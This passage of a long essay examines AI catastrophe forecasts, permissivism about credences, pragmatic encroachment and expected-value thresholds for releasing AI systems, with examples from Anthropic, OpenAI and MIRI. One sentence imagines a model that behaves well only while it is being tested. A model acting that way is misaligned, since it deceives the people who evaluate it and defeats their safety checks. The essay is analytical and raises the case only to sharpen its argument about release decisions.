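| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Much of the experts' uncertainty therefore concerns how fast AI will advance, which will become clear over time. The models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but a good record on already resolved questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

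Superforecasters do take some AI dangers seriously. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent.

Alarm has grown since these surveys, at least among people who were already worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The most influential new evidence is a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, so forecasters who read it lack evidence that METR had.

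Agreeing with others is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while those who did it worst put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the people who understood their opponents best were less worried. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate would probably predict others' forecasts badly even if she was right about the risk.

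Some critics doubt that the evidence supports any numerical estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* points out that these estimates do not come from a validated model or method. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Three mathematicians put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group thought people knew far too little to estimate it.

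### White's pill

Permissivism is the view that more than one credence can be rational on the same evidence, and its denial is called uniqueness. Morton and Paul assumed permissivism in their account of perseverance. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* explains that the view appeals to people in long disagreements because they need not conclude that they or their opponents have made a mistake. If permissivism is true, both groups of forecasters may have been rational.

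Roger White attacked the view in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). His main target was an extreme version, on which two jurors with the same evidence could rationally reach opposite conclusions about whether a defendant is guilty. One of his arguments was that evidence for guilt is evidence against innocence, so the same evidence cannot support both. A juror who admits it would be just as reasonable to believe the defendant innocent seems to have given up her grounds for believing him guilty.

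In another argument, White imagines a juror who knows that her evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, and who has a pill that will give her one of these beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, but nobody would think the pill a good way to find out whether he is guilty. White argues that if careful thought could just as rationally have led her to either belief, it gives her no better chance of being right than the pill does. If she cared only about the truth, she would then have no reason to think about the evidence.

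Miriam Schoenfield answers in "Permission to Believe" (2014) that people interpret evidence using epistemic standards, which are rules for forming beliefs from evidence. Two people can have different standards and both be rational. Each will consider her own standards a good guide to the truth, so she has a reason to think the evidence through but no reason to take the pill, whose effect doesn't depend on those standards.

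Thomas Kelly defends permissivism in "Evidence Can Be Permissive" (2014). He distinguishes the claim that different people can rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways from the claim that one person can. Someone who accepts only the first claim can agree with White that the juror should not take the pill, because given what the juror cares about, only one response is rational for her. Kelly thinks uniqueness is most plausible when the only options are believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. He thinks it is much harder to accept for credences, where it implies that if two people with the same evidence differ by a hundredth, at least one of them is irrational.

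In "When Rational Reasoners Differ" (2019), Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec describe ten people who judge a series of claims from the same evidence, each reasoning in her own way. On each claim, nine of them reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and nobody can predict who it will be. Each person is wrong equally often, so each method is right 90 percent of the time. Different methods can therefore all be much more reliable than a pill that gives people beliefs at random, which would be right half the time.

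This reply works best when the members of the group do not know one another's answers. Any two of them disagree about 20 percent of the claims, those on which one of the two is the odd one out. If they discover that they disagree about a claim, and do not know the other eight members' answers, each is equally likely to be wrong, so each should reduce her confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. The forecasters knew one another's estimates, so they cannot defend their confidence only by pointing out that their methods are usually good.

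White's arguments have not settled the matter. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* reconstructs them and concludes that they fail, while *Impermissive Bayesianism* finds the more general considerations on both sides largely inconclusive.

### Whether both groups could be rational

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a result Robert Aumann proved about people who start with the same priors (the credences they would have before seeing the evidence) and update them as probability theory requires. If these people have common knowledge of one another's rationality and resulting credences, those credences must be the same. The forecasters still disagreed, so if they met the other conditions, they must have had different priors.

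Those priors would have to be very different. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median of 20 percent corresponded to odds of 1 to 4, and the skeptics' median of 0.12 percent to odds of about 1 to 832. The odds differed by a factor of 208, down from 333 at the start. When two people agree about how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, that evidence multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. Two people whose final forecasts matched these medians, and who agreed about the strength of all their evidence, would therefore have started with odds 208 times apart.

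Kelly's example of people who differ by a hundredth does little to justify a gap this large. But both medians are well below one half, so neither group has to believe outright what the other disbelieves. The disagreement is therefore not the extreme kind that White mainly attacked.

The groups may also have had different evidence. Eight weeks was not enough for AI researchers to share everything they had learned from watching models fail, or for forecasters to share everything they had learned from years of seeing predicted upheavals not happen. Some participants may also have been wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that motivated thinking played a part, and both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The project is good evidence that disagreement about AI can persist through a great deal of discussion, but weak evidence that the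 same body of evidence permits both 0.12 and 20 percent.

### James's two aims as a formula

Permissivists still need to explain why rational people would have different standards. Kelly turns to James's point that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims, which people may weigh differently. Kenny Easwaran and others have given this idea a simple mathematical form.

Suppose that a true belief gains a person *R* and a false one loses her *W*, while suspending judgment gains and loses nothing. If her credence in a claim is *c*, the expected value of believing it is

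*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*.

This is positive when *c* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*), so she should believe the claim only if her credence is above that threshold. If she cares equally about truth and error, the threshold is 1/2. If an error is nine times as bad as a true belief is good, it is 0.9. Two people with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.8 can therefore respond differently. The one with a threshold of 1/2 believes the claim, while the one with a threshold of 0.9, who is closer to Clifford in temperament, suspends judgment.

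A person can go only so far toward James's side before her beliefs contradict each other. If *R* is 2 and *W* is 1, the threshold is 1/3. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain has a credence of 0.6 that it will not, so she would have to believe both. To rule out such contradictions, *W* must be at least as large as *R*.

This formula doesn't help the researcher, because it sets the credence she needs to believe outright that the field will solve alignment in time, and her credence of 0.2 is below every threshold it allows. *R* and *W* also measure only how good it would be to be right and how bad it would be to be wrong. If she added her extra work to *R*, she would be treating it like the prize for believing. The formula also takes probabilities as given, and the forecasters disagreed about those.

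### Pettigrew on epistemic risk

Richard Pettigrew extends James's idea to credences in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). A person who already has a credence and measures inaccuracy by squared error will always expect that credence to be the least inaccurate, so her attitude to error cannot give her a reason to change it. Pettigrew therefore considers what credences she should have before she has any evidence. She has no probabilities to calculate with then, so she has to decide how much weight to give the best and worst results.

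The simplest case has one claim that is either true or false. Suppose someone gives weight *w* to the best result and 1 − *w* to the worst. If her starting credence *c* is above one half, her squared error is (1 − *c*)² at best and *c*² at worst, so she wants to minimize

*w*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *w*)*c*².

If *w* is more than one half, this is smallest when *c* equals *w*. A starting credence of 1 − *w* does equally well, because nothing yet favors the claim over its denial. If *w* is one half or less, she does best to start at 0.5, which guarantees an error of 0.25 whatever happens. A cautious person therefore starts at 0.5, while someone who gives the best result a weight of 0.8 may start at either 0.8 or 0.2. (Pettigrew's full rule allows for any number of possibilities and gives a weight to each result, from best to worst.)

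Now suppose they all get evidence that is four times as likely if the field will fail as if it will succeed. The cautious person's credence in success falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the most hopeful person's from 0.8 to 0.5, and the least hopeful person's from 0.2 to about 0.06. All of them have responded correctly to the same evidence. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would lower the most hopeful person's credence to 0.2 and the cautious person's to about 0.06, so the differences shrink as such evidence accumulates.

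Some readers will think this permits too much, since a bold enough person could have a credence of 0.6 even after the first piece of evidence. Someone who gave the best result a weight of 0.9, for example, could start at 0.9 and still be at about 0.69. But the researcher cannot use this to raise her credence now. If she started at 0.5 and the evidence brought her to 0.2, she cannot choose a bolder starting point afterward because she would like where it leads. Her attitude to epistemic risk is an attitude to being wrong, and wanting to work harder does not change it.

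### Settling on 0.3 because it helps

Elizabeth Jackson uses permissivism to defend practical choice more directly in "A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager" (2023). Many people object that the wager asks them to believe irrationally. Jackson replies that if people's evidence permits them either to believe in God or not to, they can rationally believe for the sake of the benefits.

Suppose the researcher's evidence about alignment permits any credence from 0.1 to 0.3. By Jackson's reasoning, she may settle on 0.3 because it helps her work. The gain is likely to be small. She was assumed to do a quarter more work at 0.6 than at 0.2, so if the effect is proportional, she will do about 6 percent more at 0.3 than at 0.2.

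She also loses less. Of her two projects, the first was worth 10*c* and the second 5(1 − *c*), where *c* was her credence that the field would succeed. These are equal when *c* is one third, so she will choose the second project at every credence from 0.1 to 0.3. The extra hope will not lead her to the wrong project, as a credence of 0.6 did. It might if the projects were worth different amounts. For example, if the first were worth 15*c*, she would switch to it above 0.25.

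A credence of 0.6 is still outside her range, however much it would help her. Permissivism is a view about how much the evidence settles, so it doesn't allow her to go beyond her evidence. Even an evidentialist could accept her choice, since 0.3 fits her evidence as well as 0.2 does if permissivism is right. The benefit would then be a reason to adopt a credence that she already had adequate grounds for.

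### Arbitrary choices and convenient ranges

White's complaint about the pill applies to this choice with some force. The researcher who picks 0.3 for the sake of morale is no more likely to be accurate than if she had drawn a number from the range at random. Schoenfield's reply does not help her, because it relies on a person's trust in her own standards. If those standards already give 0.2, then by those same standards moving to 0.3 raises her expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.17. That increase is much smaller than the rise to 0.32 at a credence of 0.6, but she would still be giving up accuracy for motivation. The choice is easier to defend if she has considered the evidence and her standards leave her undecided. Even then, she could treat the whole range as her opinion instead of picking a number.

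In the first chapter of *Belief and Evidence* (2018), Ginger Schultheis argues that it cannot be rational to hold a credence at the end of the permitted range, because a person is usually unsure exactly where the range ends. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that her evidence permits 0.05 to 0.25, 0.10 to 0.30, or 0.15 to 0.35. A credence of 0.3 then has a one in three chance of being irrational, while anything from 0.15 to 0.25 is certain to be permitted, so she would do better to settle on 0.25. Schultheis takes the problem to count against permissivism, the view that every credence in the range is rational. It at least gives the researcher a good reason to avoid the top of the range.

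Someone who wants to be hopeful also has a motive to judge too generously the range of probabilities that the evidence permits. If the researcher allows herself a tenth either way, moves from 0.2 to 0.3, and then treats 0.3 as her honest estimate, she will reach 0.6 after four such steps. She can guard against this by writing down the range before she considers which part of it would help her, and by asking colleagues whose morale does not depend on the answer. She should not take the range from a survey. Informed people have put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from a small fraction of 1 percent to 80 percent, but some of them have probably misjudged the evidence, so the spread of their estimates does not measure what the evidence permits.

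She can lose money whatever happens if she uses both ends of the range, with a credence of 0.3 when she needs encouragement and 0.1 when she advises on whether to release a system. At 0.3, she would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the field solves alignment in time. At 0.1, she would sell the same ticket for $10, losing $20.

She can be cautious about a release without adopting a second credence. She can keep 0.3 and still advise against a release because a bad one would do so much harm, or she can recommend only decisions that would be reasonable at any credence in the range. Using the low end this way provides a safety margin, like designing a bridge for more traffic than anyone expects. She would have no such justification for using the low figure in her private worries and the high one in decisions about a release. If colleagues ask what she thinks, she should tell them that her evidence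 permits 0.1 to 0.3 and that she leans toward the top because it helps her work. If she gives only the 0.3, they will treat a choice she made for her own morale as evidence about alignment.

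## The train passenger and the safety decision: whether high stakes raise the standard for belief

The harm from a bad release affected what the researcher who settled on 0.3 should advise, but not what she should believe. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that stakes also affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. The best-known argument for it, in Fantl and McGrath's *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), starts with a stranger's remark about a train.

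### A stranger's word about Foxboro

A man is waiting in Boston for the train to Providence, where he will vacation with friends. As the train comes in, he asks another passenger whether it makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. The passenger says it does, and that someone told him so when he bought his ticket. The man would mildly prefer an express but does not much care. He believes the passenger, and it seems natural to say that he now knows the train stops in Foxboro.

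In the other case, a woman's career depends on her getting to Foxboro. She has a ticket for a train that leaves in two hours and will arrive just in time. She overhears the same conversation about a train that leaves in 15 minutes. She thinks the ticket seller may have misunderstood the question, or the passenger may have misunderstood the answer. She decides to check for herself, and it seems natural to say that she does not yet know the earlier train stops in Foxboro.

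The two travelers have the same evidence, since the importance of her trip does not make the train less likely to stop. If both judgments are right, knowledge depends on something besides evidence. That contradicts evidentialism as Fantl and McGrath define it, which says that two people with the same evidence about a claim are either both justified in believing it or both not. Feldman and Conee's definition has the same consequence.

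Fantl and McGrath do not think these reactions are strong enough to refute evidentialism. Their main argument is about the connection between knowing something and acting on it.

### From knowledge to action

Suppose the woman knows that the train stops in Foxboro. She also knows that if it stops there, her best option is to board immediately, because asking would waste a little effort. She can infer that boarding immediately is her best option, so it is rational for her to do it. But it is plainly not rational for her to board without asking, so she does not know that the train stops in Foxboro.

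To see why she should ask, suppose she would lose 1 unit by asking and 1,000 by riding past Foxboro, and the stranger's word supports a credence of 0.95 that the train stops there. Boarding without asking then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. She could reasonably skip the question only if her credence were above 0.999. The vacationer loses nothing if the train is an express, so he has no reason to ask.

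Fantl and McGrath extend the argument to justified belief, meaning belief on evidence good enough for knowledge. A person's rational preferences depend on her evidence and basic goals. Someone with a false belief may have the same evidence and goals as someone who knows, in which case both should prefer the same things. A person is therefore justified in believing a claim only if her rational preferences are the same as they would be if she assumed the claim was true. By this test, the woman isn't justified in believing that the train stops in Foxboro. If she assumed it did, she should prefer to board immediately, but given her actual uncertainty, she should prefer to ask.

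An evidentialist could accept the test and set the standard for justification so high that any belief meeting it would be safe to act on, whatever the stakes. Fantl and McGrath think this would rule out too much ordinary knowledge. Someone relaxing at home normally knows from memory that her car is in the driveway, although she ought to look if a life depended on it. Under the stricter standard, she would not know this, or when the post office closes on Saturdays, or which city her cousin lives in.

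Someone can know something and still have a reason to investigate it. If a person who knows it is Tuesday can win a large reward for checking the date, she should check. But she would want the reward whether or not it was Tuesday, so she still passes the test. For the same reason, a developer may already know that a system is safe and still be legally required to commission an audit.

Fantl and McGrath restrict their argument to cases where the person has no reason to think her action will affect whether the claim is true. They imagine a traveler whose sworn enemy, the conductor, will skip Foxboro if she boards and stop there if she does not. Since she has decided to stay off the train, she knows it will stop in Foxboro, but it would be absurd for her to conclude that she should board. A developer would face a similar problem with a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.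 The developer might know that the model will keep behaving well in the laboratory, but that is no reason to release it. The developer needs to know that the model would behave well if released.

### Hannah's bank and the purpose of belief

Stanley (2005) defends a similar view in a book on knowledge and practical interests. In his main example, Hannah is driving home with her wife on a Friday. They plan to deposit their paychecks, but the lines at the bank are long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If they have no bills to pay, she seems to know that it will be open tomorrow. If a large bill is due and their account is almost empty, the same memory no longer seems enough for her to know this.

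In another version, the bill is due but neither woman is aware of it. Stanley thinks Hannah still does not know that the bank will be open, because knowledge depends on what is actually at stake for her, not on how worried she feels. On this view, a developer cannot make its safety claims easier to know by failing to consider how its tests might harm outsiders.

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder give a different explanation in "Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment" (2014), based on what outright belief is for. People have too little time and attention to consider every small possibility of error each time they reason. Ross and Schroeder hold that believing a claim is being disposed to treat it as true by default, which lets a person ignore the possibility of error. This saves effort when an error would do little harm. When an error could be disastrous, the disposition may be irrational,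 even though the person's credence has not changed. The woman at the station can therefore stop believing that the train goes to Foxboro while keeping a credence of 0.95 that it does.

### Whether stakes affect knowledge or only conduct

A critic can reply that the woman knows the train stops in Foxboro but should check anyway. Fantl and McGrath find it incoherent to say that someone knows a claim, knows what it would be best to do if the claim were true, and should do something else. But people sometimes say such things. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and consults the patient's notes before removing his diseased kidney in the afternoon. When a student asks whether she knows which kidney it is, a nurse answers that of course she does, but that she should not operate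 without checking, because removing the wrong one would be terrible.

The nurse's answer sounds sensible. Fantl and McGrath would have to say that the nurse is speaking loosely, or that the surgeon doesn't know until she has read the notes. Neither reply is very convincing. The case suggests that some procedures exist to protect people even from the errors of those who know what they are doing.

Other critics try to explain why denying knowledge seems right in the high-stakes cases. The epistemologist Keith Lehrer, whom Fantl and McGrath quote, thinks that saying "I know" gives the speaker's authority for a claim, so it may be wrong to say it when a lot depends on the claim, even if the speaker does know. *Pragmatics without Pragmatism*, a reply to Fantl and McGrath, defends this kind of explanation. Another possibility is that stakes affect whether a person believes a claim at all. *Can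 We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* develops this idea from a theory on which what a person believes depends partly on how they would act. On this view, someone who insists on asking about the train does not fully believe it stops in Foxboro, so no special rule is needed for when such a belief is justified.

Stephanie Leary agrees that the woman should not believe the train stops there, but thinks the reason is purely practical. On her view, the danger counts against having the belief, much as a prize would count in favor of one, and the evidence required for justification stays the same. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) distinguish two ways practical factors could bear on a belief. They could be reasons for or against having it, or they could change how much evidence is needed to justify it. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that they change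 how much evidence is needed.

Quanbeck and Worsnip propose that strong but fallible evidence often permits a person either to believe a claim or to suspend judgment, and that practical considerations can then determine which she should do. Suppose evidence permits belief in a claim when its probability is above 0.8 and requires belief when it is above 0.99. At 0.95, either traveler could believe the claim or suspend judgment without making an epistemic mistake. The woman should suspend judgment because she could lose so much by relying on the belief. If she believed the stranger anyway, she would be imprudent, but her evidence would still justify the belief.

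Experiments give the defenders of encroachment limited support. In one, participants read versions of Hannah's story and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that she knew the bank would be open. When nobody mentioned that banks can change their hours, the average rating was 5.33 with low stakes and 5.07 with high stakes. When Sarah mentioned it, the averages were 5.30 and 4.60. On average, participants leaned toward saying that Hannah knew, even when she had a great deal to lose. Quanbeck and Worsnip describe the effect of high stakes in this and two other studies from 2010 as "weak to negligible".

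A later experiment found a larger effect by asking how much evidence someone needs. Participants read about a student who had written a two-page paper and said how many times he must proofread it before he knows that it contains no typos. The median answer was twice when little depended on the paper and five times when a lot did. But participants may have been thinking about how many times he ought to proofread the paper before handing it in. In "Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes" (2015), Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found a similar difference when they replaced "knows" with "believes", so the result may reveal little about knowledge in particular.

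These findings weaken any argument that relies on people's intuitions about the bank and train cases. They do not weaken the argument from knowledge to action, which does not depend on those intuitions. Brown's surgeon case is a more serious problem for that argument, because the surgeon seems to know a fact but still has good reason not to rely on it alone.

### The release threshold

All these philosophers can agree about when to act. Suppose that releasing a safe system gains *G*, releasing an unsafe one loses *L*, and holding the system back gains and loses nothing. If a developer's credence that the system is safe is *c*, the expected value of releasing it is

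*cG* − (1 − *c*)*L*.

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). (The formula has the same form as the one for James's two aims, but here the gains and losses are those of a decision.) The following table sets *G* at 1 and shows how a developer with a credence of 0.95 should decide:

| Loss from an unsafe release | Credence needed | Expected value at 0.95 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
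| 1 | 0.5 | +0.90 | Release |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.50 | Release |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 | Hold back |
| 999 | 0.999 | −49.00 | Hold back |

The required credence depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so even a trivial decision can require a high credence. *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* describes a man who uses the map on his phone to find a shop. Relying on the map without checking it saves him a few seconds, but if it is wrong he has to walk around several blocks, a loss about twenty times as large as the gain. He therefore needs a credence above 20/21, or about 0.952, and the map supports at most 0.95. The paper concludes that he does not know where the shop is, although hardly anything is at stake.

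The gain from a release should also include any harm it would prevent. Suppose an unsafe release would lose 999, but a safe one would gain 111 by helping hospitals stop an epidemic. The threshold is then 999/1,110, or 0.9, instead of 0.999. A developer can make the same argument about a rival that will release something worse, but it should be able to explain why its own release would prevent that.

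If releasing an unsafe system would be infinitely bad, no credence below 1 that the system is safe is high enough to justify releasing it. Fantl and McGrath accept the corresponding result for belief. In one of their examples, an option brings a small gain if a claim is true and an infinite loss if it is false, and they say that a person who is less than certain of the claim is not justified in believing it. Someone who considers human extinction infinitely bad would therefore never be justified in believing that an advanced system was safe. Treating extinction as infinitely bad is a poor guide to policy if holding back also carries some chance of extinction, because both options then have an infinite expected loss and can't be ranked by comparing those losses.

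Fantl and McGrath's view has a more awkward consequence for companies, because it measures stakes by the believer's own goals. Suppose the developer would lose 9 and everyone else 990 if a release were unsafe, while the developer would gain 1 if it were safe. A developer that cares only about itself needs a credence above 0.9 that the release is safe, so a credence of 0.95 passes Fantl and McGrath's test. A more conscientious developer with the same evidence counts the whole loss of 999, so it needs a credence above 0.999 and fails the test. Critics of encroachment complain that it lets people gain knowledge by caring less about the outcome. Clifford's ship-owner, who had insurance, could excuse his belief that the ship was safe by saying that he cared only about his own losses.

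Some supporters of encroachment avoid the problem by also counting moral considerations, such as the harm a false belief could do to others. On that version, the selfish developer is no better placed to know that its system is safe. In the decision formula, *L* must likewise include losses to people outside the company. A developer also cannot tell a hospital or a power company, without qualification, that its system is safe, because evidence that is good enough for its purposes may be too weak for theirs. It would do better to report its credence and the evidence behind it.

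### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

AI developers have begun to base decisions explicitly on what they cannot rule out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make the model harder to steal and restrict its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, and the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

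In "Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections" (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so because the model's relevant knowledge and abilities had improved. Anthropic called the measures precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model fell below the threshold.

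Anthropic changed its conduct without coming to believe that the model was dangerous. It had believed that earlier models were below the threshold, but new evidence led it to suspend judgment about this one. The stakes were already high for the earlier models. Those high stakes help explain why Anthropic wanted to rule the danger out instead of merely finding it unlikely.

Suppose the protections impose a loss of 1 unit but would prevent a loss of 100 if the model had the dangerous ability. They are worth using whenever the chance that it does is above 1 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 5 percent can therefore think the model is very probably harmless and still be right to use the protections. A supporter of encroachment would say the developer is not justified in believing outright that the model is harmless, at least while it is deciding about the protections. Leary could say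 that the evidence may justify the belief but the developer has good practical reasons not to hold it. Anthropic's announcement is compatible with both descriptions.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the model, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level for cyber capability. In OpenAI's safety framework, this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Like Anthropic, it had changed its conduct without yet deciding whether the model had the ability in question.

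On 1 September, in "Path to Astra" (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the critical level. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests and only a small group got the full capabilities. The company's stated assessment had changed from an open question in August to a definite judgment, so this time it apparently changed a belief as well as its conduct.

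The two companies' caution about capability is not evidence that their safeguards work. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous still needs a high credence that the restrictions will hold before it releases the model. High stakes make that credence harder to reach, and here an inability to rule out failure counts against release. "Cannot rule out" also needs a numerical threshold, or at least an agreed test, because nobody can rule out every danger. Without one, a company could invoke the phrase when precautions are easy and ignore similar doubts when precautions are burdensome.

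### Evidence in proportion to harm

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to apply a similar standard to one another's claims. He proposes that a safety claim should require stronger evidence the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failures are. A 99.9 percent success rate would be excellent in most AI research, he points out, but the other 0.1 percent could include the catastrophe that a safety claim is supposed to rule out. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a figure Navaie uses only as an analogy because AI researchers have no comparable record of failures and AI systems keep changing.

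Navaie's proposed code has eight principles. Researchers following it would, among other things, publish their plans before running a study, report failures as well as successes, and get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety result. Navaie says that following the code would make the evidence easier for outsiders to check, but would not certify a system as safe.

The demand for independent tests makes particular sense when the threshold is high. Suppose a developer begins with a credence of 0.9 that its system is safe. A safe system always passes its test, but an unsafe one also passes 20 percent of the time. After one pass, the developer's credence should be

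0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.978.

If two other teams run equally good tests whose errors are independent, a second pass raises the credence to about 0.996 and a third to about 0.9991, which meets a threshold of 0.999. But if the other teams' tests miss exactly the same flaws as the developer's, further passes leave the credence at 0.978, however many there are.

Navaie also looked at how often alignment papers meet such standards. His pilot covered ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on testing them for dangerous behavior, two on interpreting their internal workings and one on robustness. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

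Ten papers are too few to establish how common the practice is. Navaie's 95 percent confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so the true rate could be more than one paper in four. He also coded all the papers himself, without a second reader, and he calls the results indicative. A larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

The measure also misses most replication attempts, because other teams usually make them after the original paper is published. Counting later replications might give a less bleak picture. But developers often have to rely on a new paper for a release decision before anyone has replicated it, and in that situation the lack of independent checks at publication is what matters.

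Navaie's proposal does not depend on pragmatic encroachment. He describes epistemic norms as standards for when a claim is reliable enough to count as knowledge, which would fit Fantl and McGrath's view. But a reader who thinks stakes have no effect on knowledge could adopt the same code as a rule about which results to rely on.

### Whether stakes can make hope easier

On Fantl and McGrath's view, a possible disaster can make a belief harder to justify, but the benefits of hope cannot make a belief easier to justify. Their test is only a necessary condition for justification, so a belief can lose justification by failing it but gains none by passing it.

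They also do not count the effects of merely having a belief. In their example, a father has excellent evidence that his son committed a crime but would be miserable if he believed it. He would prefer not to believe it whether or not his son is guilty, so assuming guilt does not change his preferences. His misery therefore does not prevent the belief from being justified. The alignment researcher's extra quarter of work is a similar benefit, because it comes from her confidence whether or not the field eventually succeeds.

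Sarzano's *In Defence of Moderate Pragmatism* relies on a related distinction between the risks and the costs of believing. Roughly, a risk is a harm that follows if the belief is false, such as missing Foxboro, while a cost comes with having the belief, whether or not it is true. If only risks move the threshold for belief, a catastrophe from an unsafe release can move it but a prize for believing cannot. Alex Worsnip, whose earlier work Sarzano is answering, doubts that any principle can exclude every bribe and threat. Suppose a billionaire will fine a woman a million dollars if she falsely believes that Napoleon is dead. The fine is a risk by this definition, but it seems as unrelated to the evidence about Napoleon as the original prize was.

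Some philosophers think that less evidence is needed to justify a belief when failing to hold it would be bad. Quanbeck and Worsnip discuss a friend who is starting a doctorate. She is a typical student in her field, where about one in four never finish. Suspending judgment about whether she will finish may wrong her by casting doubt on her commitment. If so, these philosophers would require less evidence to justify believing that she will. Quanbeck and Worsnip reach a similar result without lowering the threshold for justified belief. They think the evidence already permits the belief, and that friendship makes it the better choice.

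On either view, if an alignment researcher's evidence gives her team a 75 percent chance of finishing an experiment, and the team will work better if she believes outright that it will finish, she may be justified in believing it. But her credence should stay at 0.75, because these views concern how much evidence outright belief requires and don't justify misjudging the evidence she has.

They do not support her believing that the field will solve alignment in time. Her credence in that claim is 0.2, and Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to think that it is impermissible to believe a claim when one's credence in it is 0.5 or below, however willing one is to risk error.

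The same claim can have both kinds of stakes. Suppose her evidence gives a 75 percent chance that a new training method removes deception, and believing that it works helps her finish developing it. Her employer then asks whether to release a model trained with it, and an unsafe release would lose nine times what a safe one would gain. Releasing the model is worthwhile only if the chance that the method works is at least 90 percent, so on Fantl and McGrath's view she is not justified in believing outright that it works, however much the belief helps her.

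## MIRI's 2024 change of strategy: when an unlikely solution is worth pursuing

A researcher with a credence of 0.2 that the field will solve alignment in time still has to decide what to work on. MIRI, where Soares is president, faced the same decision with a much lower estimate. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It said it had begun in 2023 to move its main effort to policy and public communication.

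### Two plans that would probably fail

MIRI had changed course before. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2020, Soares wrote that a new research push MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed".

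The 2024 update gives two reasons for the latest change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because it thought most researchers were avoiding the core difficulties. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. For example, an article by Yudkowsky was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely AI was to lead to doomsday.

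Under its new plan, MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It warned against giving up and against "piling on optimistic assumptions". MIRI thought any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people with an accurate view of the problem would be better placed to use it.

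MIRI has largely followed this plan. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven people, a governance team that briefs officials, and continued support for "a small amount" of alignment research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a daily news service about AI and mentions an op-ed that urges the US government to lead a global halt.

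No such halt exists yet, but MIRI now points to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. Its own campaign may have contributed little to those calls. In any case, whether the change of strategy was reasonable depends on what MIRI knew when it made the decision.

### A developer that kept investing in research

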